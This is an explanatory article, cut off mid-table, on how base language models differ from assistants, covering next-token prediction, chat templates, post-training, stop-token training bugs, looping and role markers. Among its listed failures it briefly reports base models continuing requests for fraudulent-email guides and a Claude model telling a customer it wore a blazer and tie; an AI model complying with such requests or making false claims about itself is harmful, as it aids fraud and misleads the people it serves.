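# How base language models differ from assistants, and which failures special tokens can fix

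## What does a base model do with a question, and how does an assistant differ?

A large language model is a neural network that computes what text is likely to follow a given text. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict each word or word piece in a very large body of text from the pieces before it. Current models train on trillions of these pieces. The result is a base model. Post-training, which includes all later training that shapes behavior, turns the same network into an assistant, which answers users in a consistent, helpful role. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on assistants. Few of their users have seen a base model, although the makers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma publish base versions alongside their assistants.

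The difference between base models and assistants became a practical problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Customers had to write prompts carefully to get it to perform tasks, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment research, illustrated this with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with similar requests, to explain climate change and then the big bang, as Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. In the version in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 might instead discuss gravity and relativity, because it was guessing how the text would continue on "a random webpage". InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures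 and sent them back to earth.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. Most are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer word such as "tokenizer" may split into "token" and "izer". *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a string and a candidate token and returns the probability that this token comes next. The definition does not include a user or a question. To produce text, software runs the function on the prompt, draws one token according to the probabilities (a step called sampling), appends it, and runs the function again on the longer string.

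QSTN's *Guide*, the manual of a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, reports a model's probabilities for a single step. The model is Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model from Alibaba, and the question is what one would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon. When the choice is limited to the four answer letters, the model gives A (read a book) a probability of 0.658, B (take a walk) 0.227, C (cook a meal) 0.054 and D (listen to music) 0.061. Sampling from these probabilities would produce B in more than one run out of five. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of A rises to about 0.88, and as T approaches zero, it approaches one.

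Some vocabulary entries, called special tokens, are reserved for marking structure, such as the end of a text or the start of a speaker's turn. Each has its own number in the vocabulary, and the model learns what it signals through training. A base model typically has very few special tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists one for the beginning of a sequence, one for its end, and one for padding, which fills out short texts when the network processes many together. The end marker is also the stop token, so generation ends when the model samples it or when the text reaches a length limit.

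Pretraining scores each prediction by its loss, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the average loss, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. The best possible base model therefore produces each continuation as often as it would appear in real documents. Training favors useful text only where that text is also likely. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) distinguish the objective of predicting the next token of a webpage from that of following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

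Developers pretrain models to predict text because accurate prediction takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model has to multiply to accurately continue a document containing "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A base model can therefore be able to answer a question and still produce something else.

### One question, many possible documents

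Take a bare question as the prompt, "What caused the First World War?", with nothing before or after it. Text like this turns up in many kinds of document, and a good predictor has to spread its probability over all of them. In symbols:

p(text | prompt) = Σ p(kind | prompt) × p(text | prompt, kind)

The sum runs over kinds of document. The first factor is the weight of each kind given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to p(kind) × p(prompt | kind), so a kind gets a large weight if it is common in the training text and the prompt fits it well. The second factor describes how a document of that kind continues. The table gives invented numbers for four kinds.

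| Kind of document | Weight after the prompt | What tends to come next | Chance that it is an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz sheet | 0.40 | Another history question | 0.10 |
| Forum thread | 0.30 | The asker's name, or more detail about an essay due on Monday | 0.30 |
| Exam paper | 0.20 | "(10 marks)" and the next question | 0.05 |
| Interview with a historian | 0.10 | The historian's reply | 0.90 |

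Multiplying each weight by its chance and adding the products gives 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.23. A base model with these statistics answers the question less than one time in four, no matter how much history it has learned. Answering more often would increase its pretraining loss. If we divide all continuations into answers and non-answers, a model that gave answers a probability of 0.95 after this prompt would have an average loss of about 2.32, compared with 0.54 for a model that gave them their true probability of 0.23. Further pretraining would therefore push the first model's probability of answering back down toward 0.23.

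The equation is a discrete version of one in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), with "kind of document" in place of their "concept". The paper is about in-context learning, in which a base model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. If GPT-3 is given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", the most likely next word is "Polish". In their account, the model infers a concept from the examples, here something like a biography in which nationality follows name. They prove that, if the concepts differ enough from one another, the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

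The proof applies to documents generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, a fairly simple statistical process, and the supporting experiments used a small synthetic dataset. Real web text is messier. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models learned better from examples even at the same pretraining loss, which their theory does not explain. So the mixture is best taken as a description of what a good predictor's output should look like, not as a claim that the network stores a list of document kinds.

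This description fits actual outputs well. In *How language models are trained* (2026), staff at the University of New Mexico gave the prompt "List three causes of World War I." to Ministral-3-8B-Base, a base model from the French company Mistral. The model produced text in the form of a page from a homework-help site, which corresponds to the forum thread in the table. The page had the asker's username and number, a date in November 2013, the time of the last update, a heading for one answer, and the name of the person who had answered. The printed output contains no causes of the war.

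A short addition to the prompt can change which kind of document the model continues. Suppose "Answer:" follows such a question in one quiz sheet out of ten, one exam paper out of twenty, one forum thread out of a hundred and one interview out of a thousand. Adding it to the prompt raises the weight of quiz sheets from 0.40 to about 0.75 and cuts the weight of interviews to almost nothing. It also brings the text to a point where an answer comes next in every kind of document, which probably matters more. The behavior of the small Qwen model from the quiet-afternoon survey fits this account. QSTN reports that, given only the question and options, the model wrote about how "each option is answered by a percentage". It produced the letter A when the prompt ended in "Answer: (", and also when the prompt ended like an interview transcript, with a label for the participant's response.

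The same trick can be extended to make a crude assistant without any post-training. Marks and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model continue the assistant's part. In an early version from 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

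### From base model to assistant

Lambert shows how post-training changes the response to one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush". It then moves on to John McCain, an executive order dated September 1, a deadline under a gambling law, an entry about plant breeders' rights and a calendar note on the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, says in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and when his two terms began and ended, then stops. The base model gave the right name in its first three words, but it had no indication that only the name was wanted.

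When the prompt is a question, the two kinds of model differ in more than length. The notebook *Base Model vs. Instruction-Tuned Model* gives two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B the prompt "What should I do on my upcoming trip to Paris?" The instruction-tuned version outputs suggestions to visit the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Notre-Dame and to stroll through Montmartre. The base version's output starts with a request for more details about the trip, followed by its own request for tips, an apology that "as an AI language model" it has no information about the trip, and a numbered list of general travel advice. The quoted phrase presumably comes from chatbot output in its pretraining text. The comparison is a little unfair to the base version, because the notebook gave only the instruction-tuned version a system message about helping travellers and a short greeting to start from.

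Four steps lead from the one kind of model to the other.

Developers first choose a chat template, a fixed format that software applies to a conversation before passing it to the model. In a common design, each message opens with a special token and the name of a role: "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the service, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Another special token closes the message. The input ends with the opening of an assistant message, and the model generates the rest.

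The next step is instruction tuning, which trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses written into the chat template. The loss is still −log q, as in pretraining, but the text changes, and usually so does the loss mask, which sets which tokens the model is trained to predict and which serve only as context. Developers mask out the user's messages so that the model learns to produce replies, not requests. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and had contractors write the responses.

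In preference training, people or other models compare several responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r. It learns scores for which σ(r(a) − r(b)) matches the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b, where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. Either way, each judgement now covers a whole response, and the model gets evidence about what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

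In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the score comes from a reward model, this is the final part of preference training and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Since 2024, developers have added another stage in which a program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether code runs.

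After the later training stages, the assistant still generates text one token at a time with the same sampling loop. But its probabilities no longer estimate how often a continuation occurs in any collection of documents, because those stages optimise for scores instead.

### Seven failures

When a person asks a base model a question, its output can fail as a reply in a few recognisable ways. Staff at the University of New Mexico call such outputs "characteristic, not defects", which is mostly right by the standard of pretraining.

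- Running on past the answer. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the prompt held five worked examples, the base versions frequently went on to write further questions and answers of their own.
- Repeating. At a temperature of 0.1, the Ministral base model can fall into a loop of variations on one question or phrase. Once a pattern has occurred a few times, the likeliest next token is often the one that continues it, and a low temperature removes most chances of escape.
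- Writing the user's turn. The researchers behind *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models generate the user's next message after an assistant's answer. Given a sum about arm wrestling and its solution, Qwen3.5-27B reproduced the original problem character for character. A smaller relative, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a sensible challenge to an astrophysics answer, asking where a distance in the calculation had come from. In a deployed chat service, either message would put words in the user's mouth.
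- Continuing the question. One prompt from Cheng and colleagues describes Clara, a student who has a job and a full course load, and requests an original solution to her problem. Gemma-3-12B's base version added a promise of "partial credit for good ideas", as if it were finishing the assignment sheet. Llama-3.1-8B's wrote one more question about what Clara should do.
- Stating falsehoods. Many documents repeat common errors, and a model that predicts them well repeats the errors too. Ask what happens to someone who breaks a mirror, and a page of folklore continues with seven years of bad luck. Models also make things up: on tasks where the output should draw only on the text supplied, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs.
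- Answering in the wrong persona. A persona is the set of traits, values and style that a model attributes to the speaker whose text it writes. The Qwen base model changed from traveller to chatbot in the middle of its reply about Paris. Post-training does not abolish the problem. Marks and colleagues recount how a Claude model in charge of a vending business told a customer that it was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie".
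- Failing to decline harmful requests. If a prompt reads like the opening of a guide to writing fraudulent emails, the likely continuation is the rest of the guide, since few such guides break off with a refusal. Training on instructions can aggravate this: OpenAI warned that models which follow instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

### Boundary and content

The seven failures seem to fall into two groups, boundary failures, which concern when to stop and who is speaking, and content failures, which concern what is said. Running on and writing the user's turn are clear cases of boundary failure. Continuing the question is another, since the model has missed where the asker's text ends and someone else's begins. False statements and compliance with harmful requests are content failures, because they can occur even in a reply that begins and ends in the right place.

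The hypothesis to test is that special tokens can fix boundary failures but can't fix content failures on their own. A boundary is a position in the text, which a token can mark, but marking the end of a sentence doesn't make the sentence true.

Part of this division has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of generation. At every step the model draws either an ordinary token or the stop token, and Cheng and colleagues show that this is equivalent to deciding first whether to stop and then, if not, which token to write. The uncertainty of a whole output splits in the same way:

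H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X)

Here X is the prompt, N is the length of the output, Y is its text, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term on the right is uncertainty about length, and the second is uncertainty about content once the length is fixed. The parallel is limited because entropy measures spread rather than error, and the formula doesn't represent who is speaking. The probability of stopping at each step also depends on the text so far, so better content may well lead to better stopping.

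Two of the seven failures, repetition and persona, are hard to classify. A stop token would end a repetition loop early, but the output might still be three copies of one sentence and no answer. Persona is even harder to classify, because a role marker can establish that the assistant is speaking without specifying what the assistant is like, including whether it is an AI system or a human.

There are also early signs that the groups are less distinct than the hypothesis requires, because ordinary text can mark a boundary too. The "Answer: (" cue needed no special token, and QSTN ended the output by having the serving software cut it at the closing bracket. Text markers can also end the output too early. When a coding prompt ended with the three backticks that close a code block, the base models that Cheng and colleagues tested often stopped immediately and returned nothing, until the researchers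 removed the backticks.

The instruction-tuned models in the same experiments raise the more serious worry. Given an unfinished sentence to complete, they sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted, because the chat template presented the sentence as a user's message. Every reply these models learned from in post-training used that template, so a template built to mark boundaries may afterward affect content too. A fair test has to separate a token's own effect from the effects it gained through training. The hypothesis would be wrong if role markers made a base model more truthful or more likely to refuse before it had seen any example of an assistant's reply.

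## Why do base models run on past the answer, and what does stop-token training fix?

Running on past the answer should be the easiest case for the hypothesis that special tokens fix boundary failures, because a model ends its output by predicting a stop token and runs on when it doesn't predict that token in time. But having a stop token isn't enough to prevent the failure.

### Stopping as a prediction

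Let h_t be the probability of the stop token at step t, given all the text before it. The chance that the output is still going after n steps is the product

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

Suppose the stop token makes up 0.1% of a training corpus, and a model has learned this frequency but nothing about where documents end. Then h_t is 0.001 everywhere. After finishing an answer, the model has a 0.999^100, or about 0.90, probability of writing at least 100 more tokens, and about half of its outputs continue for at least 693 more. A model that has learned where answers end, and gives the stop token a probability of 0.9 there, runs on only one time in ten.

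The average pretraining loss hardly shows whether a model recognises the end of a document, so a developer who watches only the loss curve could easily miss a model that can't stop. Only one position in a thousand is the end of a document. At that position, the loss is −log 0.001, or 6.9, if the model uses the bare frequency, and −log 0.9, or 0.1, if it recognises the ending and gives it a probability of 0.9. Averaged over all tokens, the losses differ by less than 0.01.

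Most base models do learn where documents end, but in pretraining the stop token marks the end of a document, which is often not the end of an answer. On a quiz sheet with twenty questions, each followed by its answer, only the last answer ends the document. If the model can't tell how far down the sheet it is, the correct probability of a stop token after an answer, h_t, is about 0.05, so even the best possible predictor runs on 19 times out of 20. This is probably why the base models that Cheng and colleagues gave five worked examples went on to write further questions. Training on text in which the stop token directly follows an answer would change this. Instruction tuning provides this training, as long as the loss includes the stop token at the end of each response.

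A base model may run on because it correctly predicts that the document continues, or because its stop token is broken. The effect of training on the stop token is clearer in the second case.

### The Baidu experiment

The best evidence comes from a bug described in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026). They continued pretraining a partly trained base model at Baidu, the Chinese search company, on 200 billion tokens, of which half were general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. They ran sixteen benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, before and after. Fifteen scores rose, but the score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

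Li and colleagues checked whether the new data had damaged the model's reasoning by examining its outputs for 5,545 BBH questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. The scoring program extracts an answer from each output and compares it with the key. The median length of these extracted answers had grown from 3 characters to 96. In 69.25% of cases the extracted text began with the correct answer, up from 50.39% before the extra training. But the program accepted only 37.34% of these, because in the rest more text followed the answer. When asked about a man who had died after receiving a drug he was allergic to, the model correctly answered "Yes", then continued with the address of a page on a financial analysts' forum and the heading "Calculating expected return". About 60% of the unwanted suffixes began with the marker that starts a web page in Baidu's training format.

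The training data had correctly placed stop tokens, which made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 200 million tokens over the run. But the training code masked their loss, so they served only as context for the next document and the model was never trained to predict them. Li and colleagues then changed only the loss mask, so that the stop token counted toward the loss. The BBH score after this change was 66.44.

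| Model | Correct answer comes first | Accepted when it comes first | Accuracy on these questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 50.39% | 99.82% | 50.30% |
| After it, stop-token loss masked | 69.25% | 37.34% | 25.86% |
| After it, stop-token loss counted | 69.31% | 99.69% | 69.09% |

In each row, accuracy is the product of the two percentages before it, up to rounding, so we can separate the effect of better stopping from that of better reasoning. The masked model already put the correct answer first in 69.25% of cases. If we keep that figure and change only the acceptance rate to 99.69%, accuracy comes to 69.04%, almost exactly the 69.09% that the repaired model reached. Better stopping therefore accounts for practically all of the 43-point gain. The extra pretraining had already improved the model's answers, but the scores didn't show it because the model failed to stop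 after them.

"Correct answer first" is a slightly generous measure, since it counts an output of "(A) and (B)" as correct when the key is "(A)". Such cases must be rare in the repaired model, where only 0.31% of the outputs that began correctly had anything after the answer. The audit also covers only 85% of BBH. Scores also rose sharply on the rest, which includes questions with free-text and numerical answers, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the masked model had the right answer there.

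The arithmetic of the loss suggests that the fault was a bit worse than the missing supervision they describe. A language model gives every token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Let h be the probability it gives the stop token. Training raises the stop token's score in proportion to 1 − h wherever that token comes next, and lowers it in proportion to h wherever another token does. These pushes balance when h equals the true frequency of stopping. Masking the stop token's loss removes every upward push and leaves the downward ones, so the model gradually learns not to stop. This would explain why a model that used to end its answers cleanly lost the ability, instead of just failing to improve.

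Most of the other benchmarks barely changed after the repair. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, went from 79.16 to 79.00, and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, went from 51.53 to 51.43. Evaluators usually score PIQA by comparing the probabilities of the given options, so the model has no opportunity to run on. The largest gain outside BBH was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, which rose from 32.32 to 42.07, or 16 more problems solved. HumanEval runs the model's code, so a stray web page after a correct function would make it fail. That may explain the gain, but Li and colleagues didn't audit these outputs. They also trained only one model under each condition, so differences of about a point could easily be noise.

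The same paper describes a failure that better stopping could not have fixed. Li and colleagues tested a model on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, using a different starting checkpoint from both the one with the stopping bug and the repaired model. Its BBH score of 60.51 suggests that it already stopped well enough. Given 128 attempts at each problem of the 2026 contest, it solved none, so there were no correct answers for a stop token to reveal. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, including 10 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics exercises chosen to match the kinds of steps it got wrong. After that, it solved 26.67% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 6.67% for a model trained on the same amount of untargeted exercises.

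*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a study of a model that writes chest X-ray reports, also supports the separation between learning what to write and learning when to stop. Training aimed at the content of the reports, such as the names of diseases, improved the content but left little probability on the stop token where a report should end. Adding the stop token to the loss made its probability peak sharply at that position.

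In Baidu's data the special token was correctly placed throughout, but it did not help the model stop until training required the model to predict it. This qualifies the hypothesis, because the token only provides a target for the training that fixes the failure.

### Padding, mismatched tokens and stop strings

Fine-tuning can reproduce Baidu's bug by accident. Developers normally mask padding tokens out of the loss. If a model has no padding token, they often use the stop token instead. Sabr Research's *Fixing EOS Token Errors*, a guide for people whose fine-tuned models won't stop, does this in its code. The shortcut is harmless if the training code masks padding by its position. But if the code masks every token that has the padding token's ID, it also masks the real stop token at the end of each response. The model then learns to write good answers but gets no training in ending them.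 Developers can check for this by confirming that the last token counted toward the loss in any training example is the stop token.

The opposite mistake, counting all the padding, makes models stop too early. *BackPlay* (2026) reports this for LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. LLaDA's developers padded every example to a fixed length with stop tokens and treated these as ordinary text to predict. At a length of 1,024 tokens, a 100-token response would be followed by more than 900 stop tokens, so the model learned that a stop token is a good guess almost anywhere. *BackPlay* solved this by counting only the first 16 stop tokens after each response.

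Even a model that has learned to stop perfectly will run on if the software ignores its stop token. This happened when Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. *Llama 3 8B Instruct Inference* (aliozts, 2024) reported on April 18 that the 8-billion-parameter assistant was failing to stop in vLLM, a program for running language models. The assistant was producing a special end-of-turn token, but the settings files told the software to stop at a different token, which marks the end of a whole text. *Update generation_config.json* (abhi-db) explained that the assistant had learned to produce the end-of-turn token because Llama 3's chat template closes each message with it.

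The results looked just like the failures of a base model. One user found that the assistant went on to "generate new text for the user". Another posted a sample in *Not stopping after first generation* in which the assistant repeatedly said goodbye to itself, each time in a new message. abhi-db fixed this without any training by adding the end-of-turn token to the list in the settings file, and Meta adopted the change. Some people still had the problem because their program removed special tokens from the output by default, and they had to switch this off before the program would recognise the end of a turn.

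Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, part of the manual for a model-training toolkit, explains why such mismatches are easy to create. Several files can specify a stop token, but in the widely used Transformers library only the generation settings determine when the output ends. Llama 3 assistants now have three stop tokens in those settings, one each for the end of a text, a message and a turn.

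A mismatch can also arise between two models in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites work from September 2026 that traced growing output length in distillation to the teacher and student preferring different stop tokens.

A stop string can end a model's output without retraining. It is a piece of ordinary text, such as "Question:", and the serving software cuts the output when the model generates it. This works with any model, including a base model that is correctly predicting the rest of a quiz sheet. It may be enough for a narrow task with a fixed format.

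But a stop string only catches continuations that someone has anticipated. In the Baidu case, an obvious stop string would have been the marker that opens a web page. About 60% of the unwanted suffixes began with it, so cutting there would have raised the acceptance rate from 37% to about 75%, compared with 99.69% after training. A stop string can also match too early. A blank line is reasonable for cutting one-sentence answers, but it would remove everything after the first paragraph of a longer one. And because the model's probabilities stay the same, it runs on again once someone removes the string.

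### Loops that never reach the stop token

All of these remedies depend on the model reaching a point where it makes sense to stop, and sometimes it never does. In one output that Li and colleagues examined, the model responded to a question about the date of a meteor shower by repeating "March 5, 1973 minus 7 days", and the scoring program found no answer in it.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* how a model can run forever even though every text it learned from was finite. In the networks they consider, the internal values stay within fixed bounds, so the probability of the stop token at each step is always above some positive number ξ. The chance of continuing for n steps is then at most (1 − ξ)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If the software samples from all the model's probabilities, every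 output eventually ends.

Most software doesn't sample from the whole vocabulary, because doing so now and then produces a very odd word. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If the stop token is outside the permitted set at every step, the output never ends. Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen by constructing a small network that always ranks the stop token last, so its outputs never end with greedy decoding, even though they always end with full sampling.

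This also happened in practice when they fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on Wikipedia passages that all ended in a stop token. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of its outputs had not ended after 500 tokens. The stop token was in the data and in the loss, so neither Baidu's bug nor the padding bug caused this.

Their main remedy was to rebuild the model's final layer so that the probability of stopping can only rise as the text gets longer. All outputs then ended within the limit, but the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss, where lower is better) rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Texts that ended could also still be nonsensical. In an earlier experiment with a smaller network, a model with this kind of final layer ended a sentence about Du Fu, an eighth-century Chinese poet, by calling him a member of the Order of the British Empire.

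Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, identified why the cost was so high. Consider the sentences "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The probability of stopping should be high after "boy", but once a comma has followed, it should drop again. A probability that can only rise has no way to represent this. They replaced it with

h_t = 1 − (1 − s_t)(1 − ε)^t

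where s_t is the network's own estimate, between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant. This allows h_t to go up and down, but never below 1 − (1 − ε)^t, a floor that slowly rises to one.

With ε at 0.00001, a fine-tuned GPT-2 had about the same perplexity as the ordinary version, 20.69 against 20.72. But 23% of its greedy outputs still ran past 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary version. The improvement was small because at this setting the floor takes about 69,000 tokens to reach one half, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. When Choi and colleagues made ε fifty times larger, the share of outputs running past 1,000 tokens fell to 7%, but perplexity rose to 21.63. With smaller networks, they found that too large an ε cut texts short. A proof that every output eventually ends can therefore be of little use when the limit is a thousand tokens. Researchers have since made base models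 answer instructions partly by using a simpler hand-written rule that raises the stop token's probability as the output grows.

Looping became less common as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, but it came back with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several on AIME problems. They counted an output as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its outputs, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its outputs, compared with 4% for its teacher, and its rate was 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones.

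The student loops more often than its teacher, which a perfect copy would not do, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause. In their simple model of one such error, the teacher reaches a point in a solution where it takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell it apart from four other possible steps. The student minimizes its training loss by dividing the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding takes the most likely option, so the student restates, arrives at the same choice and restates again.

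Small networks trained on an artificial path-finding task with these probabilities looped at low temperature, as the argument predicts. Real reasoning is more complicated, but in one of the real traces examined, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating a fact about how to form two-letter words, and its teacher made substantial progress when it took over from just before the final loop. Raising the temperature removes most loops because the model then sometimes takes a less likely step. But it doesn't teach the model which step is right, and the small models' solutions remained much longer than their teacher's.

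In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on 700 tasks chosen because they tend to cause loops, including long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of statements.

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.57% | 1.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 18.86% | 10.43% |
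| Qwen3-14B, base | 20.57% | 0.19% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 21.99% | 5.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.90% | 0.00% |

Loops of digits occurred at similar rates in all three kinds of model, so post-training had not fixed them. Loops of statements were rare except in reasoning models, so this kind of repetition comes mainly from post-training. The tasks were meant to provoke loops, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. On problems from the 2025 AIME, most of the models looped rarely or never. Closed models from 2025 did better than most open ones. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 7% of the 700 tasks, and all of its loops were of digits.

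Duan and colleagues also found that when a loop begins, the entropy of the next token drops toward zero, as the model becomes almost certain of the next word in the cycle. Every other token, including the stop token, then has almost no chance, so the product at the start of this section stays close to one for as long as the loop lasts. In loops of statements, the model first repeats the same ideas in different words, often in sentences that start with "But" or "Wait", and only later repeats itself exactly. A program could detect this and end the output, which would save computing time, but the problem would still be unsolved.

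### Stopping too early

Making the stop token more likely is also not always safe, because models can stop before they have finished. He et al. found both faults in the same small model. They studied self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a reference solution but the student doesn't. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student has written.

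On 500 mathematics problems, a student based on Qwen3-1.7B failed 236, and the teacher solved 210 of those. The student's solution was shorter than the teacher's in 93 of the 210. He and colleagues deleted the stop token from these 93 student solutions and let the teacher continue. It wrote more in 51 cases and reached the correct answer in 34. This suggests that the student had stopped too soon, but it is weaker than the direct evidence they take it to be, because the teacher could see the reference solution while it continued. Some of the 34 successes may owe more to that reference solution than to the extra steps. In contrast, 7.55% of the trained student's outputs on three contest benchmarks reached the length limit, and many of these were mostly repetition.

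They tried a separate remedy for each fault. The first concerns only the decision to stop. If q is the teacher's total probability for its stop tokens and p is the student's, it adds the loss

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is smallest when p equals q. The remedy for repetition doesn't involve the stop token at all. He and colleagues collected passages in which the model had begun to repeat itself for the third time and added a loss of −log(1 − p) for each token of the repeated text, where p is that token's probability. This makes the repetition less likely after the same beginning.

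| Training | Average accuracy | Outputs that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation alone | 22.99% | 7.55% |
| With stop-or-continue loss | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| With repetition loss | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| With both | 27.82% | 4.77% |

Training the stopping decision accounted for most of the accuracy gain, and penalising repeated text accounted for most of the reduction in endless outputs. With both losses, more outputs hit the limit than with the repetition loss alone, presumably because a model that is more likely to continue has more chances to get stuck. Some outputs became longer and others shorter, so average length barely changed, from 5,219 to 5,198 tokens, and doesn't show the effect of the training. The gain over plain self-distillation was smaller in larger models, at 1.32 points for 8 billion parameters compared with 4.84 for 1.7 billion.

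Models can also learn to stop early from their training examples. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) studied image-captioning models. These contain language models that can write long texts, but after training on short captions they stop after about ten words. The researchers trained them further only to lower the probability of the stop token at the end of each caption, without guidance on what to write instead. For BLIP-2 with a T5 language model, average length on a set of detailed captions rose from 9.6 to 34.1 words, and a score for how completely and accurately the captions covered the image rose from 37.3 to 46.5.

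For the same model, it mattered whether training or software made the change. When the software banned the stop token, the captions became almost as long as they did with the additional training, but their coherence, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.13 to 1.33. With the training, it was 3.27. However, the longer captions produced after training also mentioned more objects that weren't in the image. A change to the stop token alone made the models both more informative and more prone to false statements, so a boundary setting can affect content by changing how much the model says.

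The right strength for the stopping signal is hard to find in other settings too. In the study of X-ray reports, giving the stop token extra weight in the loss reduced overlong reports but made some reports end too soon. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a diffusion language model. When the stop token could fill any position without restriction, 20% of outputs had one before position 128. When the researchers prevented the model from predicting it until the final step, 22.9% of outputs had no stop token at all, and the HumanEval score was 14.0. Letting the model predict the stop token at any time but not accepting it until the end worked best, with a HumanEval score of 46.0.

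A fixed adjustment works poorly here because the right moment to stop depends on whether the answer is finished, and sometimes on whether it is correct. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) teaches this dependence through training examples that each contain a first answer and a critique of it. A stop token immediately follows the critique if it confirms the answer, but if it finds an error, the example continues with a revision instead. The loss mask excludes the wrong first answer, so the model reads it without learning to produce it. Because the model learns to stop based on its own critique, it will stop after a wrong answer if the critique mistakenly approves it.

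## What do role markers in the prompt do?

Chat templates use role markers to show who wrote each message and who should write next. A stop token can end a reply, but it doesn't provide this information. The markers turn a conversation into one long document for the model to continue.

### One conversation as tokens

OpenAI (2025) published a full description of Harmony, the chat template for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights. In its example, a person asks "What is 2 + 2?", gets an answer, and then asks "What about 9 / 2?" The table lists the tokens in the order the model processes them. The last three rows add an invented answer to the second question so the sequence can serve as a training example.

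| Tokens, in order | Where they come from | Does the loss count them? |
|---|---|---|
| Message-start token, the word "user", content-start token | Software | No |
| What, is, space, 2, +, space, 2, ? | Person | No |
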